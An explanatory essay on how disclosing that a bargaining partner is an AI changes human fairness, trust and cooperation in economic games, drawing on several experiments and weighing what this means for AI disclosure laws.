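# How being told a counterpart is an AI changes human bargaining and fairness, and what that implies for disclosure rules

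## The games, the labels and what restoring fairness could mean

Most research on bargaining between people and AI systems uses short games, played for small sums, in which people divide money with, trust or cooperate with a computer program. Much of it examines whether people behave differently when they know that their partner is an AI, and they often do. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a review of this literature, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) describe a recurrent "machine penalty", in which people tend to cooperate less with a partner labelled as a machine than with one labelled as human. The term also fits lower offers and weaker trust.

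The penalty matters for law because the European Union and parts of the United States now impose disclosure duties, which require a provider or user of an AI system to tell people they are dealing with an AI. People receive this information through an identity label, a statement before or during the interaction that the counterpart is an AI or a human. Labels can be false, and experimenters have found false ones useful. If a label changes how people bargain, a disclosure duty affects their behaviour as well as informing them. Whether the change is for the better depends on what fair behaviour towards a machine would be and on what people would have done without the label.

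### The games

The dictator game is the simplest of the standard games. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to another, who has no say. The dictator has no strategic reason to give, so the gift measures concern for the other person. *Economic Games*, a guide for researchers by Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), puts the average gift at 30% of the sum, with about a third of dictators giving nothing and another third giving half or more.

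The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer suggests a division, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Responders' decisions show their minimum acceptable offer, the smallest share they will take. Researchers often measure it by asking responders in advance how they would answer every possible offer. Proposers offer about 40% on average. Responders rarely reject offers that high, but they reject nearly all offers under 10%. Proposers presumably anticipate these rejections, so their offers measure kindness less clearly than a dictator's gift does.

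In the trust game, a trustor sends some of her money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the trustee decides how much to send back. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness. Trustors typically send half of what they have and trustees return about 37% of the tripled sum, so a trustor gets back roughly 1.11 for every 1 she sends.

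In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Their choices reflect both their willingness to cooperate and their beliefs about what the other player will do. Thielmann and colleagues cite an average cooperation rate of 47%, from studies that range between 5% and 97%, so results depend heavily on a study's design.

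The donation game is a simple prisoner's dilemma defined by two numbers. A player can pay a cost C to give the partner a larger benefit B, and the game measures whether people will do so. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) sets out the payoffs: each player earns B − C if both give and nothing if neither does, while a lone giver loses C and the partner gains B. With B = 3 and C = 1, mutual giving earns each player 2, and exploiting a giver earns 3. As C approaches B, according to *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), the game becomes zero-sum and cooperation becomes a pure transfer from one player to the other.

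### Why people turn down money

A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer next to nothing. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) pooled 875 ultimatum offers from earlier experiments. Of these, 71% were for between 40% and 50% of the money, and only 3.8% were for less than 20%. Large stakes did not change offers much. In an Indonesian experiment where the sum to be divided was worth three months' income, 57% of offers were still between 40% and 50%.

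Fehr and Schmidt explain this by a dislike of unequal outcomes. For two players they write a person's utility as

U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0)

where x is the person's own payoff and y is the other player's. The weight a is envy, the sting of having less than the other. The weight b is guilt, the discomfort of having more, and the model assumes that guilt weighs no more than envy.

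If a proposer offers s from a pie of 10, with s below 5, the proposer keeps 10 − s. Accepting is then worth s − a(10 − 2s) to the responder, where a measures the responder's envy. Rejecting is worth zero, so the responder rejects any offer below 10a/(1 + 2a). That threshold is 3.33 when a = 1 and 1.67 when a = 0.25. It is zero for a responder with no envy and approaches 5 as a grows, so every responder accepts an equal split.

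A fairly selfish proposer who knows the threshold will offer exactly that amount. Suppose a responder's envy weight is 1 towards people and 0.25 towards machines. Learning that the proposer is a machine would halve her minimum acceptable offer, and a machine programmed to maximise its owner's profit and given her threshold would cut its offer from 3.33 to 1.67. In this model, her greater tolerance of unfair machines lowers her earnings.

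The rival explanation is that people punish unkindness. Fehr and Schmidt describe an earlier model by the economist Matthew Rabin in which an act counts as unfair if the intention behind it is hostile. *Why social preferences matter* distinguishes reciprocity from inequity aversion. Reciprocity is a response to a friendly or hostile act, which people make even when they expect no material gain from it, while inequity aversion concerns the outcome.

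There's decent evidence for both. In the experiments of *Rejecting unfairness* (2013), participants answered offers on their own behalf and also on behalf of a third party, whose money alone was at stake. They rejected unfair offers about as often in either role, which is hard to explain by personal insult. But a taste for equality can't be the whole story either. *Inequality signals in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex inform social preference models* (2018) reports a game in which 48 responders could pay to reduce a proposer's earnings, and 38 of them at least once pushed the proposer below themselves. Nobody with the Fehr–Schmidt utility would do that, since it costs money and creates a new inequality. (Fehr and Schmidt did think that people who enjoy being ahead exist. They left them out because such people hardly affect equilibrium behaviour in the games they were modelling.)

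A machine proposer can affect the two motives differently. People envy someone who is better off, so envy depends on who receives the machine's share. If it goes to a human beneficiary, a real person who receives the money an AI player earns, then y in the formula is that person's payoff and the threshold should stay the same. If nobody receives it, it isn't clear what y refers to, and the responder may have no one to envy. Anger depends on hostile intentions, and a program with no intentions cannot insult anyone, wherever the money goes, although a responder may well see an owner's intentions behind it.

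Experimenters have not always separated who decides on an offer from who gets the money. In the ultimatum task described in *Social reward and nonsocial reward processing across the adult lifespan* (2024), participants received offers from strangers and from a computer, and the instructions said that the computer's winnings would return to the lab's general funds. A participant who accepted more offers from the computer might have been more forgiving of an algorithm, or might not have cared how much money the lab kept. An AI delegate, meaning an AI that makes decisions on behalf of a particular person, separates the two factors because it changes who decides while the money still goes to a person.

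### Early studies with computer opponents

The best-known comparison is a brain-imaging study by Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*. While in a scanner, 19 responders played ten rounds with human partners they had met beforehand and ten with a computer, with $10 to divide in each round. The human and computer offers were identical: five equal splits, one offer of $3, two of $2 and two of $1. Responders accepted all the equal splits. They rejected about half of the $2 offers and about three fifths of the $1 offers from people, and rejected both significantly less often when they came from the computer. The anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust, also responded more strongly to unfair offers from people. Sanfey and colleagues concluded that the same small sum provoked a stronger emotional reaction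 when a person had offered it.

The study is more useful for the question of labels than it was meant to be, because the human partners did not choose their offers. A preset algorithm generated all the offers, and participants saw either a photograph and a name or a picture of a computer. So the partner's conduct was the same throughout and only the label differed. No participant voiced any suspicion at debriefing. But the sample is small, with each comparison based on 38 decisions for each kind of partner, two per participant.

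The result is less settled than some later writers have suggested. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability and anger* (2024) goes too far in stating that the usual pattern of rejections appears only when responders believe they are playing against another human. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* (2013) reports a version with an added "dummy" player, who receives a share but has no say. Responders accepted 52% of offers from human proposers and 53% from computers. When only the responder's own share was unfair, median acceptance was slightly lower for computers (29%) than for human proposers (33%). The gap was largest when the responder got a fair share and the dummy did not. The median responder accepted 52% of these offers from people and 67% from computers. Individuals varied so widely that this gap deserves little weight by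 itself, but it suggests that leniency towards machines depends on whose share is unfair.

Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025) found the reverse of the 2003 result. In their 21-round ultimatum game, reported in *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, participants rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than those from a human.

People may have become harder on machines as the machines have become more capable, but too much else changed between the studies to be sure. For example, over 21 rounds people can reject an offer to try to get a better one next time, which isn't possible in a single round with each partner.

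In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked people what others would consider appropriate and paid them for matching the most common answer. The two experiments used representative samples, the first British and the second American, with 2,658 participants in total, and the AI always acted on behalf of a person. In the dictator game, participants rated the equal split most appropriate for both humans and language models, but they judged eight of the eleven possible splits less appropriate when a language model made them, including every split that favoured the dictator. In the ultimatum game, they found it no more acceptable to reject a low offer from a language model than one from a person. They found it more acceptable to reject a generous offer from a language model, apparently because such an offer shortchanges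 the person the model works for.

Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that the machines in the earlier experiments were unsophisticated, and that offers from a modern language model may now provoke some of the emotional reaction that Sanfey and colleagues found only with people. They also note that they measured judgements about behaviour, which need not match what people do when their own money is at stake. The safest reading of the whole series is that "computer" has never been one fixed treatment, since its effect on a responder depends on what kind of machine she imagines and whom she thinks it serves.

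### Partner, belief and label

The partner's actual identity, its label and the participant's belief about it can all vary independently. In the scanner study, an algorithm produced every offer while the label alternated between person and computer, and as far as anyone could tell, participants believed the label. An experiment that pairs some people with humans and others with a truthfully labelled AI changes all three factors at once. If the AI also plays differently from a human, participants may be reacting only to how it plays, not to the label.

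The solution is to vary the partner's actual and reported identities independently. Yasseri and colleagues cite a 2019 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in which participants played with a human or a bot and were told either truthfully or falsely which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting participants to cooperate, but disclosing that they were bots removed this advantage. Without the false labels, the experiment could not have shown that the bots' strategy was good and that the loss came from the bot label.

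A label can affect behaviour only through belief. Someone who had already guessed learns nothing from it, and someone who distrusts it may carry on as before. The choice of comparison therefore matters a great deal for legal questions. Studies of the machine penalty compare a known AI with a known human, which fits a firm that replaces its human agents with an openly labelled AI. A disclosure duty instead tells people that a counterpart they were already dealing with is an AI, so the right baseline is what they believed before. Some of them will have known that the partner might be an AI but not whether it was, which experimenters call an opaque condition. Others will have wrongly taken it for a human.

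A made-up example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose people offer 4 out of 10 to a partner they know is human and 3 to one they know is an AI, so the machine penalty is 1. Suppose also that 40% of partners are human and everyone knows this. People who can't tell which kind of partner they have offer everybody the weighted average, 3.40.

| Actual partner | Offer with no labels | Offer when every AI carries a label |
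|---|---|---|
| Human (40% of partners) | 3.40 | 4.00 |
| AI (60% of partners) | 3.40 | 3.00 |
| Average | 3.40 | 3.40 |

Here the duty lowers the offer to each AI partner by 0.40, well short of the full penalty. It raises the offer to each human partner by 0.60, because the absence of a label now shows that a partner is human. The average offer stays the same, so the duty only shifts money from AI partners to human ones.

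If people instead wrongly believe that every partner is human, they offer 4 to everybody. A disclosure duty then lowers the offer to each AI by the full penalty and the average offer to 3.40, while human partners gain nothing. Generosity does fall in this case, but the part that is lost depended on a false belief.

Real people may not average so neatly. Uncertainty might make them warier than the odds warrant, or they might give an unknown partner the benefit of the doubt. We can find out only from an experiment with an opaque condition, such as the five-game experiment that Dvorak and colleagues ran with ChatGPT in 2025.

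### Three senses of restoring fairness

Strictly, restoring fairness means bringing behaviour back to the level people show towards a partner they know is human. Supporters of labels may want this or something quite different, and the same evidence can count for a label under one meaning and against it under another.

Restoring fairness could mean **equal treatment**, where people treat an AI as they would treat a person. The relevant gap is between how people treat a known AI and how they treat a known human. A truthful "AI" label is an odd way to close that gap, since it appears when people know they face an AI. A false human label would do better on this measure, as the bots in the 2019 experiment did when they passed for people. It's also unclear why anyone should want equal treatment for its own sake. A low offer to a program whose earnings go to nobody deprives no one, but the same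 offer to an AI delegate leaves less money for the person it represents.

A label might instead protect people from unfair treatment by a hidden AI. The label then succeeds if the person fares better than she would with the same AI unlabelled, and how she treats the AI matters only insofar as it affects how she fares. The Fehr–Schmidt example shows that a label doesn't automatically protect her. If the label lowers her minimum acceptable offer, as the 2003 result would suggest, an AI that anticipates this can offer her less. If the label raises that minimum, as the 2025 result would suggest, she may hold out for a better share, but she also risks rejecting more offers and getting nothing. In a setting like the dictator game, where she has no move, the label can't improve her share unless it embarrasses whoever deployed the AI.

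**Fairness between people.** Labels might help people stay fair to each other by showing them who is human. In the table, this effect is the rise from 3.40 to 4.00. A study can detect it only by measuring how people treat human partners when some other partners are machines. Most experiments look at how people treat the AI, so the effect is easy to miss.

An effect in the other direction is also possible. *AI-induced indifference* (2025) reports four experiments with 2,425 participants in total. In the first, people received an unfair allocation from either an AI or a human and then, in an unrelated decision, could pay to punish a human who had acted unfairly. People treated unfairly by the AI were less willing to pay. Follow-up experiments traced this to blame. People blamed the AI less than a human for the same unfairness, and less blame went with less desire to punish injustice later.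 If knowing that an AI was responsible lowers blame, a label could weaken the enforcement of fairness among humans while helping people tell who is human. But the experiments compared an AI with a human, whereas a disclosure duty would reach people who would otherwise not know that an AI had treated them unfairly. Without a label, they may have blamed a person who didn't exist, or nobody in particular.

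## Five games against ChatGPT, with and without disclosure

An AI that bargains in ordinary life usually acts for a person, who gains or loses by the result. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) studied this arrangement in an online experiment with 3,552 people. Of these, 2,905 played five two-player games in which ChatGPT could decide in place of one player, and the other 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. (The paper's methods section counts 2,947 players, a difference too small to affect the results.) The player whose decision ChatGPT took over kept the earnings, so ChatGPT was an AI delegate and a low offer to it always cost a person money.

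### The games and the treatments

Three of the games are familiar. In the ultimatum game, players had 10 units to divide. In the trust game, the trustor could either keep 2 units or send both, which then became 6. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 5 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 8 and the cooperator earned 1.

The other two games offer no reward for exploiting a partner. In the stag hunt, two cooperators earn 8 each and defecting against a cooperator earns only 5, so a player who expects cooperation should cooperate. The reason to defect is fear that the partner will defect, since a lone cooperator earns 1 and two defectors earn 4 each. In the coordination game, each player picks one of five planets, and most people pick Earth. The players earn 5 each if they match and 2 each if they don't.

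The ultimatum and trust games have two roles each, so there were seven decisions. Everyone made each decision twice, once as the player with AI support and once as the player without it. Nobody learned the outcome of any game until the end, and one randomly chosen interaction determined each pair's pay.

In the *transparent random* treatment, ChatGPT randomly took over the supported player's decision half the time. The other player gave two answers, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT. In *transparent delegation*, the supported player chose whether to hand the decision over, and the other player again gave two answers. In *opaque delegation*, the supported player had the same choice, but the other player gave a single answer without knowing whether the human or ChatGPT had made the decision. The first two treatments work like an accurate identity label.

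Each treatment also had a personalised version, which made six groups of about 500 people each. Players in these versions first answered seven either/or questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. ChatGPT was then instructed to make its decisions like a person with those preferences.

### How people treated a known AI

Across the four transparent groups, people treated ChatGPT differently from a human in every decision.

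| Decision | Partner known to be AI | Partner known to be human |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer (out of 10) | 4.53 | 4.81 |
| Minimum acceptable offer (out of 10) | 4.17 | 4.12 |
| Trustors who sent money | 62% | 74% |
| Amount trustees returned (out of 6) | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 56% |
| Cooperation in the stag hunt | 70% | 76% |
| Players who picked Earth | 60% | 69% |

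All seven differences are statistically significant, though several are small. The minimum acceptable offer rose by only 0.05. One might have expected it to fall, because responders in the 2003 scanner study tolerated more from a computer. It may have risen instead because ChatGPT's share went to a person whom responders could envy, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Part of the penalty came from beliefs about what ChatGPT would do. Participants rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people. But ChatGPT always cooperated in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so the 30% who defected against it in the stag hunt lowered their own earnings as well as their partner's. Participants had better grounds for suspicion in the trust game, where ChatGPT often sent money but returned little, and in the coordination game, where it rarely picked Earth.

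Trustees returned 0.20 less when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them. Mistaken beliefs can't explain this, because a trustee moves last and the partner can't respond. Trustees may have felt they owed less to someone who had not personally taken the risk. Participants also said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person (2.99 against 3.26 on a scale from 0 to 4). The money went to a person either way, so who makes the decision seems to matter in itself.

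Dvorak and colleagues summarise these results in a payoff index, which averages the seven decisions on a common scale. In the basic transparent random treatment, the index was 0.65 for decisions towards ChatGPT and 0.69 towards humans. The gap was twice as wide under transparent delegation, at 0.63 against 0.71. But they found no significant difference in prosocial behaviour between people whose partner had chosen to delegate and those whose partner had lost the decision by chance. Some of the wider gap may come from people being a little kinder to partners who had kept the decision for themselves.

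Personalising the AI didn't reduce the penalty. The index for decisions towards it was 0.66, against 0.65 without personalisation. Participants thought the personalised version matched the other person somewhat better, but they didn't think it represented that person adequately. Experience with ChatGPT didn't reduce the penalty either, although nearly half of the participants had used it before. The penalty was smaller among people who considered AI trustworthy and larger among those who found its decisions hard to predict.

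The index oddly counts a higher minimum acceptable offer as a gain, on the theory that rejecting low offers upholds a norm of fairness in the long run, even though each rejection destroys money. This hardly matters in practice. A rise of 0.05 in one of seven decisions adds about 0.001 to the index, and the result holds when the researchers reverse the sign. The index's name is more misleading, because the index measures behavior rather than earnings.

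### What the penalty cost

In the 2024 preprint of *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues estimated that AI involvement cut expected earnings by 6%, from 5.06 units to 4.74. The losses ranged from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game. They matched people's decisions towards ChatGPT with other people's decisions towards ChatGPT, so the estimate describes two humans who each believe that the other is an AI. It does not include ChatGPT's own choices.

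The published version drops the 6% figure and removes "welfare-reducing" from the title. Its new simulations include ChatGPT's actual decisions, which turns most of the losses into gains. Average expected earnings rise in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, for both roles in the ultimatum game, and for the trustee in the trust game. They fall in the coordination game, and for the trustor when ChatGPT takes over at random. ChatGPT offered more than people did, accepted lower offers and always cooperated, which outweighed people's worse treatment of it.

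A rough calculation from the prisoner's dilemma figures shows that the gains were not shared evenly. Two people who each cooperate 56% of the time earn an average of 4.37 each. Against a ChatGPT that always cooperates, a person who cooperates 49% of the time earns 6.53, while the person ChatGPT represents earns 2.96. The pair's average rises to 4.75, but the represented person earns about a third less than she would in a game between two people.

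Most of her loss comes from ChatGPT's unconditional cooperation. If people had cooperated with it as often as they did with humans, she would have earned 3.24, so the machine penalty accounts for 0.28 of the loss. The penalty also adds 0.21 to the other player's earnings, so in this game it mostly moves money from the AI's user to the person facing the AI.

According to the published discussion, transparency had the most pronounced negative effects on payoffs. That is true of the payoff index, but it fits poorly with the simulations a few pages earlier. It is safer to conclude that people treat another player worse when they know that player is using an AI, which can raise or lower the two players' combined payoff depending on how the AI plays.

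The penalty also depends on how the AI plays. The five games used the 30 January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which chose its moves in advance and never communicated with the players. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play prisoner's dilemmas with a chat before each round. An agent told to balance its own interest against the common one drew about as much cooperation as a human partner, even though people knew it was a machine. A purely helpful agent and a selfish one drew less. The key results stayed the same when the researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI, which suggests that once people could talk to the agent, its behavior mattered more than whether it was labeled as an AI.

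### How people treated an unknown partner

The most important result for disclosure rules is that people who didn't know whether they faced a human or ChatGPT (the opaque treatment) acted much like people who knew they faced a human (in the transparent random treatment). The first group scored 0.71 on the payoff index and the second scored 0.69, and their choices were similar for every decision in every game.

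These people had good reason to suspect an AI. The instructions had described ChatGPT, and they had all been able to delegate decisions to it themselves. Players in the opaque groups delegated 41% of their decisions, and in a questionnaire afterwards participants said others were likely to delegate.

The statistical test behind this comparison could detect only whether the opaque group scored lower than the other group, so its p-value of 1.000 does not show that the two behaved alike. A regression in the preprint is more informative. Dvorak and colleagues combined all the treatments and found average scores of 0.649 towards a known AI, 0.709 towards a known human and 0.703 towards an unknown partner. Uncertainty about the partner therefore removed about nine tenths of the penalty towards a known AI.

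That is more than the odds warranted. If people had simply averaged their behaviour towards the two kinds of partner, with ChatGPT behind 41% of the decisions, they would have scored

0.41 × 0.649 + 0.59 × 0.709 = 0.684.

They scored 0.703, so they gave the unknown partner the benefit of the doubt.

In the previous section's made-up example, where people did average, labelling every AI moved money from AI partners to human ones without changing the total. Here, a label would lower the score towards AI partners from 0.703 to 0.649 and raise the score towards human partners only from 0.703 to 0.709. Human partners would gain almost nothing because people were already treating unknown partners as human. The average over all partners would fall to 0.684.

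What people believe before disclosure also matters less than in that example. People who were unsure whether they faced an AI or a human behaved almost exactly as they did towards humans, so labelling the AI brings its user nearly the full machine penalty even if nobody had mistaken it for a human.

It isn't clear why people were so generous. In the preprint, Dvorak and colleagues call it leniency. People may think it worse to wrong a human than to be too kind to a machine. If so, the generosity could last. They may also have given the matter little thought, since nothing prompts a player who enters a single answer to imagine ChatGPT on the other side. In that case, the generosity might fade as AI counterparts become common.

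A bigger problem with the design is that people in the transparent treatments answered for a human and for ChatGPT side by side. Asking for two answers encourages people to give different ones, and some may have treated ChatGPT less favourably because the question implied that they should. Players in the opaque treatment gave only one answer, so the treatments differed in both what people knew and how they answered. No group gave a single answer for a partner labelled as AI, which is the situation a disclosure duty creates.

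Scores towards known humans were close to those towards unknown partners, so any distortion was probably in the scores towards AI. The true effect of a label could well be smaller than 0.054, but the experiment can't show by how much. It also had no feedback or repeated play, which might have corrected people's beliefs about the AI.

Dvorak and colleagues conclude that transparency is not enough and needs support from measures that raise public trust in AI, such as independent testing. Their results give some reason to think such measures could work, because much of the penalty came from pessimism about an AI that was in fact very cooperative. But they did not test any such measure, and the one remedy they tried, personalisation, failed.

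Disclosure also slightly reduced how often people used the AI. They delegated 38% of decisions when the other player would know and 41% when the other player would not. They delegated the trust decision most often (51% and 55%) and the stag hunt least often (24% and 28%). They also rated open delegation as slightly less appropriate than hidden delegation, perhaps because they expected others to react badly to it. Players who delegated did not have to write a short justification for their choice, so the three-point difference in overall delegation is more informative than the levels.

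The penalty may not extend to people who use AI only to help with wording. Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, had trustees in a trust game write messages asking for money, some with AI predictive text. Telling the trustors about the AI's help made little or no difference to how much they sent. A person still decided how much to give back in that game, whereas the AI made the decision in the ChatGPT games.

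### Can people recognise an AI without a label?

Dvorak and colleagues tested whether people can spot an AI without being told by showing their 647 raters pairs of decisions, one human and one from ChatGPT, and paying a bonus for picking out ChatGPT's. From the decisions alone, raters did no better than guessing except in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time because ChatGPT always cooperated. In the coordination game, they did worse than guessing.

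Raters did better when they also saw a short written justification for each decision, beating chance in every game except the coordination game. ChatGPT's reasons were more technical and often referred to expected payoffs, while people used simple language. Knowing that one of the two was an AI made the task easier than it would be in real life, but the researchers also made it harder by removing statements that gave the answer away and correcting the human writers' typing errors.

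*A moral Turing test*, a series of experiments with written justifications for moral and other choices, found a similar level of skill, with people identifying the source more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. They were also less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whoever the author was. Suspecting that a text is AI-written can therefore have some of the effect of a label, even when the author is human.

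Conversation gives people more clues, but recent language models can pass for human in text. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had people chat with a human and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, but only 36% of the time without that persona. In a later test with 15-minute conversations, people picked GPT-5, with the same persona, 59% of the time. Frequent chatbot users were no better at spotting the AI than anyone else.

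Both versions of GPT-4.5 were prompted to seem human, and the gap between 73% and 36% came from a paragraph of advice on style. Whoever deploys a model therefore has a good deal of control over how recognisable it is. A firm that wants its system to pass as human can write such a paragraph, so the people dealing with that firm may be the ones who most need a disclosure label.

Other text experiments give mixed results. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Turing test in Finnish, judges were right in 47% of their final verdicts, wrong in 44% and undecided in the rest, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The test had only 36 games. People did much better in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where they told AIs from humans with 72% accuracy. But the AIs there wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, which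 was an obvious clue and one a deployer could remove. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people which of two group discussions was real, and they were right 61% of the time.

AI speech has been easier to recognise. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, played short recorded dialogues to 397 people and asked whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. Listeners took the nine speech systems for human only 7% to 31% of the time. The systems kept track of the conversation well, but their rhythm, intonation and emotional expression gave them away. Experience with AI helped here, with accuracy of 79% among the most familiar listeners and 64% among the least familiar. The judgments were made by September 2025, and speech systems may have improved since.

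Listeners also made the opposite mistake, taking real people for machines in 13% of the English dialogues between humans and 30% of the Chinese ones. The generosity in the opaque treatment came from people who were unsure about their partner. But someone who feels certain that a human is a machine may treat that person as the players treated ChatGPT. A reliable rule that every AI must carry a label would protect people from this mistake.

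## Bargaining with an AI whose earnings do or do not go to a person

In the five games with ChatGPT, a person always kept what the AI earned, so those games couldn't show whether people were reacting to the AI that made the decision or to the person who got the money. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) separated the two in a laboratory experiment at the University of Osaka. They had 78 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, bargain over 100 points in each of ten rounds. One group of 26 bargained with each other. Another 26 faced OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose points went to nobody, and the last 26 faced GPT-5.4 under a rule that could pay its points to another participant. All of them knew whether they faced a person or an AI, so the experiment has no opaque condition.

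### How a round worked

A round had up to three stages. The first player offered the second player part of the 100 points. The second player could accept or make a counteroffer, and the first player could accept that or make a final offer. If the second player rejected the final offer, both got nothing. Participants swapped roles at random from round to round.

Delay reduced the value of each point, especially for the second player. A point was worth 0.6 to the first player and 0.4 to the second in stage 2, and 0.36 and 0.16 in stage 3. Suppose the first player offers 40 points. If the second player accepts, she earns 40 and he earns 60. If she refuses and proposes 55 for him and 45 for herself, and he accepts, he earns 55 × 0.6 = 33 and she earns 45 × 0.4 = 18. If he refuses too, and she accepts an equal split in stage 3, he earns 50 × 0.36 = 18 and she earns 50 × 0.16 = 8.

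Two players who cared only about their own points would reason backwards from the end. In stage 3 the first player could keep everything, worth 36 to him. He would therefore accept 60 in stage 2, because 60 × 0.6 = 36. The second player would then keep 40, worth 16 to her, so she would accept 16 in stage 1 and he would offer no more.

Almost nobody bargained this way. People's opening offers averaged about 40, and 253 of GPT-5.4's 260 opening offers were exactly 40. When Fu and colleagues separately asked the model to explain such offers, it mostly cited the cost of delay and the other player's incentive to accept early, and seldom mentioned fairness.

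These payoffs make rejections easy to interpret. Even if the second player refused 40 and then won all 100 points in stage 2, they would be worth only 40 to her. Nobody could profit within the round by turning down GPT-5.4's usual offer. Nor could a rejection teach it to offer more next time, because it kept no memory between rounds. (Participants knew which model they faced but not how the researchers had prompted it, so some may have tried.)

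### What a human beneficiary changed

| | Human opponent | GPT-5.4, points go to nobody | GPT-5.4, points may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's mean opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% of 102 | 86.0% of 129 | 97.6% of 126 |
| People's mean earnings as first player | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
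| People's mean earnings as second player | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

Proposers offered 3.5 points less to GPT-5.4 than to a human. Dvorak and colleagues found a similar penalty of 2.8 points out of 100 in their ultimatum game, but their participants answered for a human and for ChatGPT side by side, which may have exaggerated the difference. In Osaka, each person met only one kind of opponent, and the penalty still appeared. About half of the Osaka penalty comes from the equal splits. If the 18 extra equal splits that humans received had been offers of 38, the average offer to a human would have been about 1.7 points lower.

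The label "AI" may not explain the whole penalty, since GPT-5.4 also played differently from a person. In every group, opening offers fell by about a point per round as proposers learned how low an offer they could make and still have it accepted. The estimated gap between offers to humans and offers to the AI was 3.1 points in the first five rounds and 4.1 points in the last five. The first gap was too small to be statistically significant in a sample of this size. Some of the gap may reflect what proposers learned about GPT-5.4's willingness to accept.

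Proposers made similar offers whether or not the AI's earnings went to a person, but this is only weak evidence that the beneficiary had no effect. Fu and colleagues estimate that having a human beneficiary raised offers by 0.2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. The data are consistent with effects from roughly −3 to +3.5 points, and an effect at the top of that range would close the whole gap.

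Responders accepted low offers from GPT-5.4 about as often as low offers from people when its points went to nobody, but much more often when the points could go to another participant. The difference rests on 18 rejections against 3. Fu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but their test treats every decision as independent. Each person decided about five times as responder, so a few people could have produced many of the 18 rejections. The difference is still significant, with a p-value of about 0.02, in the researchers' regression, which accounts for repeated decisions by the same person and controls for offer size. That is respectable for 26 people per group but much less conclusive than the first result.

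The payment rule makes the responders' leniency more impressive. In the beneficiary group, a coin flip decided whether a participant was paid for her own points or for those an AI in the same role had earned against someone else. Her own points therefore counted only half the time, which halved what she could expect to lose by rejecting an offer out of annoyance. She still rejected fewer offers. Participants were not told explicitly that the AI's points might pay another person and had to infer it from the rule about their own pay. Afterwards, 24 of the 26 said they had known, although 15 said it hadn't affected their decisions much.

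A simple reading of the Fehr–Schmidt model predicts the opposite result, because a responder who knows that a person gets the AI's share has someone to envy and should become harder to satisfy. But this person was a bystander who hadn't made the offer and might not have approved of it. Rejecting an offer of 40 points would have punished nobody who deserved it and could have deprived the bystander of 60 points.

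The person who received the AI's earnings mattered to responders but not to proposers. To explain this, Fu and colleagues point to the proposer's strong bargaining position, which was especially profitable against the AI and may have outweighed a mild concern for someone else. A simpler explanation is that a proposer gives up one of her own points for every point she hands over, whereas a responder who accepts 40 lets the other side have 60 and earns more than she would by refusing. Even a faint concern for the beneficiary could therefore change a responder's decision, while it would take a strong concern to change a proposer's.

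Second players earned an average of 40.2 points when a person might benefit from the AI's earnings and 36.7 when nobody would, because they lost less money by rejecting offers. With controls for personal characteristics, this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Players failed to reach an agreement in 11 of 130 rounds against human opponents, 5 of 260 against the AI with no beneficiary, and none of 260 against the AI with one.

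### Who people think gets the money

A much larger experiment supports the idea that people care who receives the money, though they will give up only a limited amount of their own. For *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) recruited 1,198 Americans online, 899 of whom made decisions. Each decision-maker chose 30 times between two divisions of money, one of which was better for her. Some played a dictator game. Others played a version in which the partner had first decided whether to let them choose, a move that could be kind or unkind. The researchers randomly assigned people to six groups, which differed in who the partner was and what happened to the partner's money.

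| Partner and destination of the money | How often people shared |
|---|---|
| Human, who keeps it | 29.9% |
| Machine, money goes to an uninvolved participant | 24.3% |
| Machine, money goes to its programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine, no information about the money | 14.5% |
| Machine, which "keeps" it | 13.4% |
| Machine, money goes to nobody | 9.4% |

People who knew only that they faced a machine shared about half as often as people who faced a human. Telling people that a human would receive the machine's earnings closed roughly three fifths of that gap. They still shared less through a machine than with a person directly, even though a person got the money in both cases.

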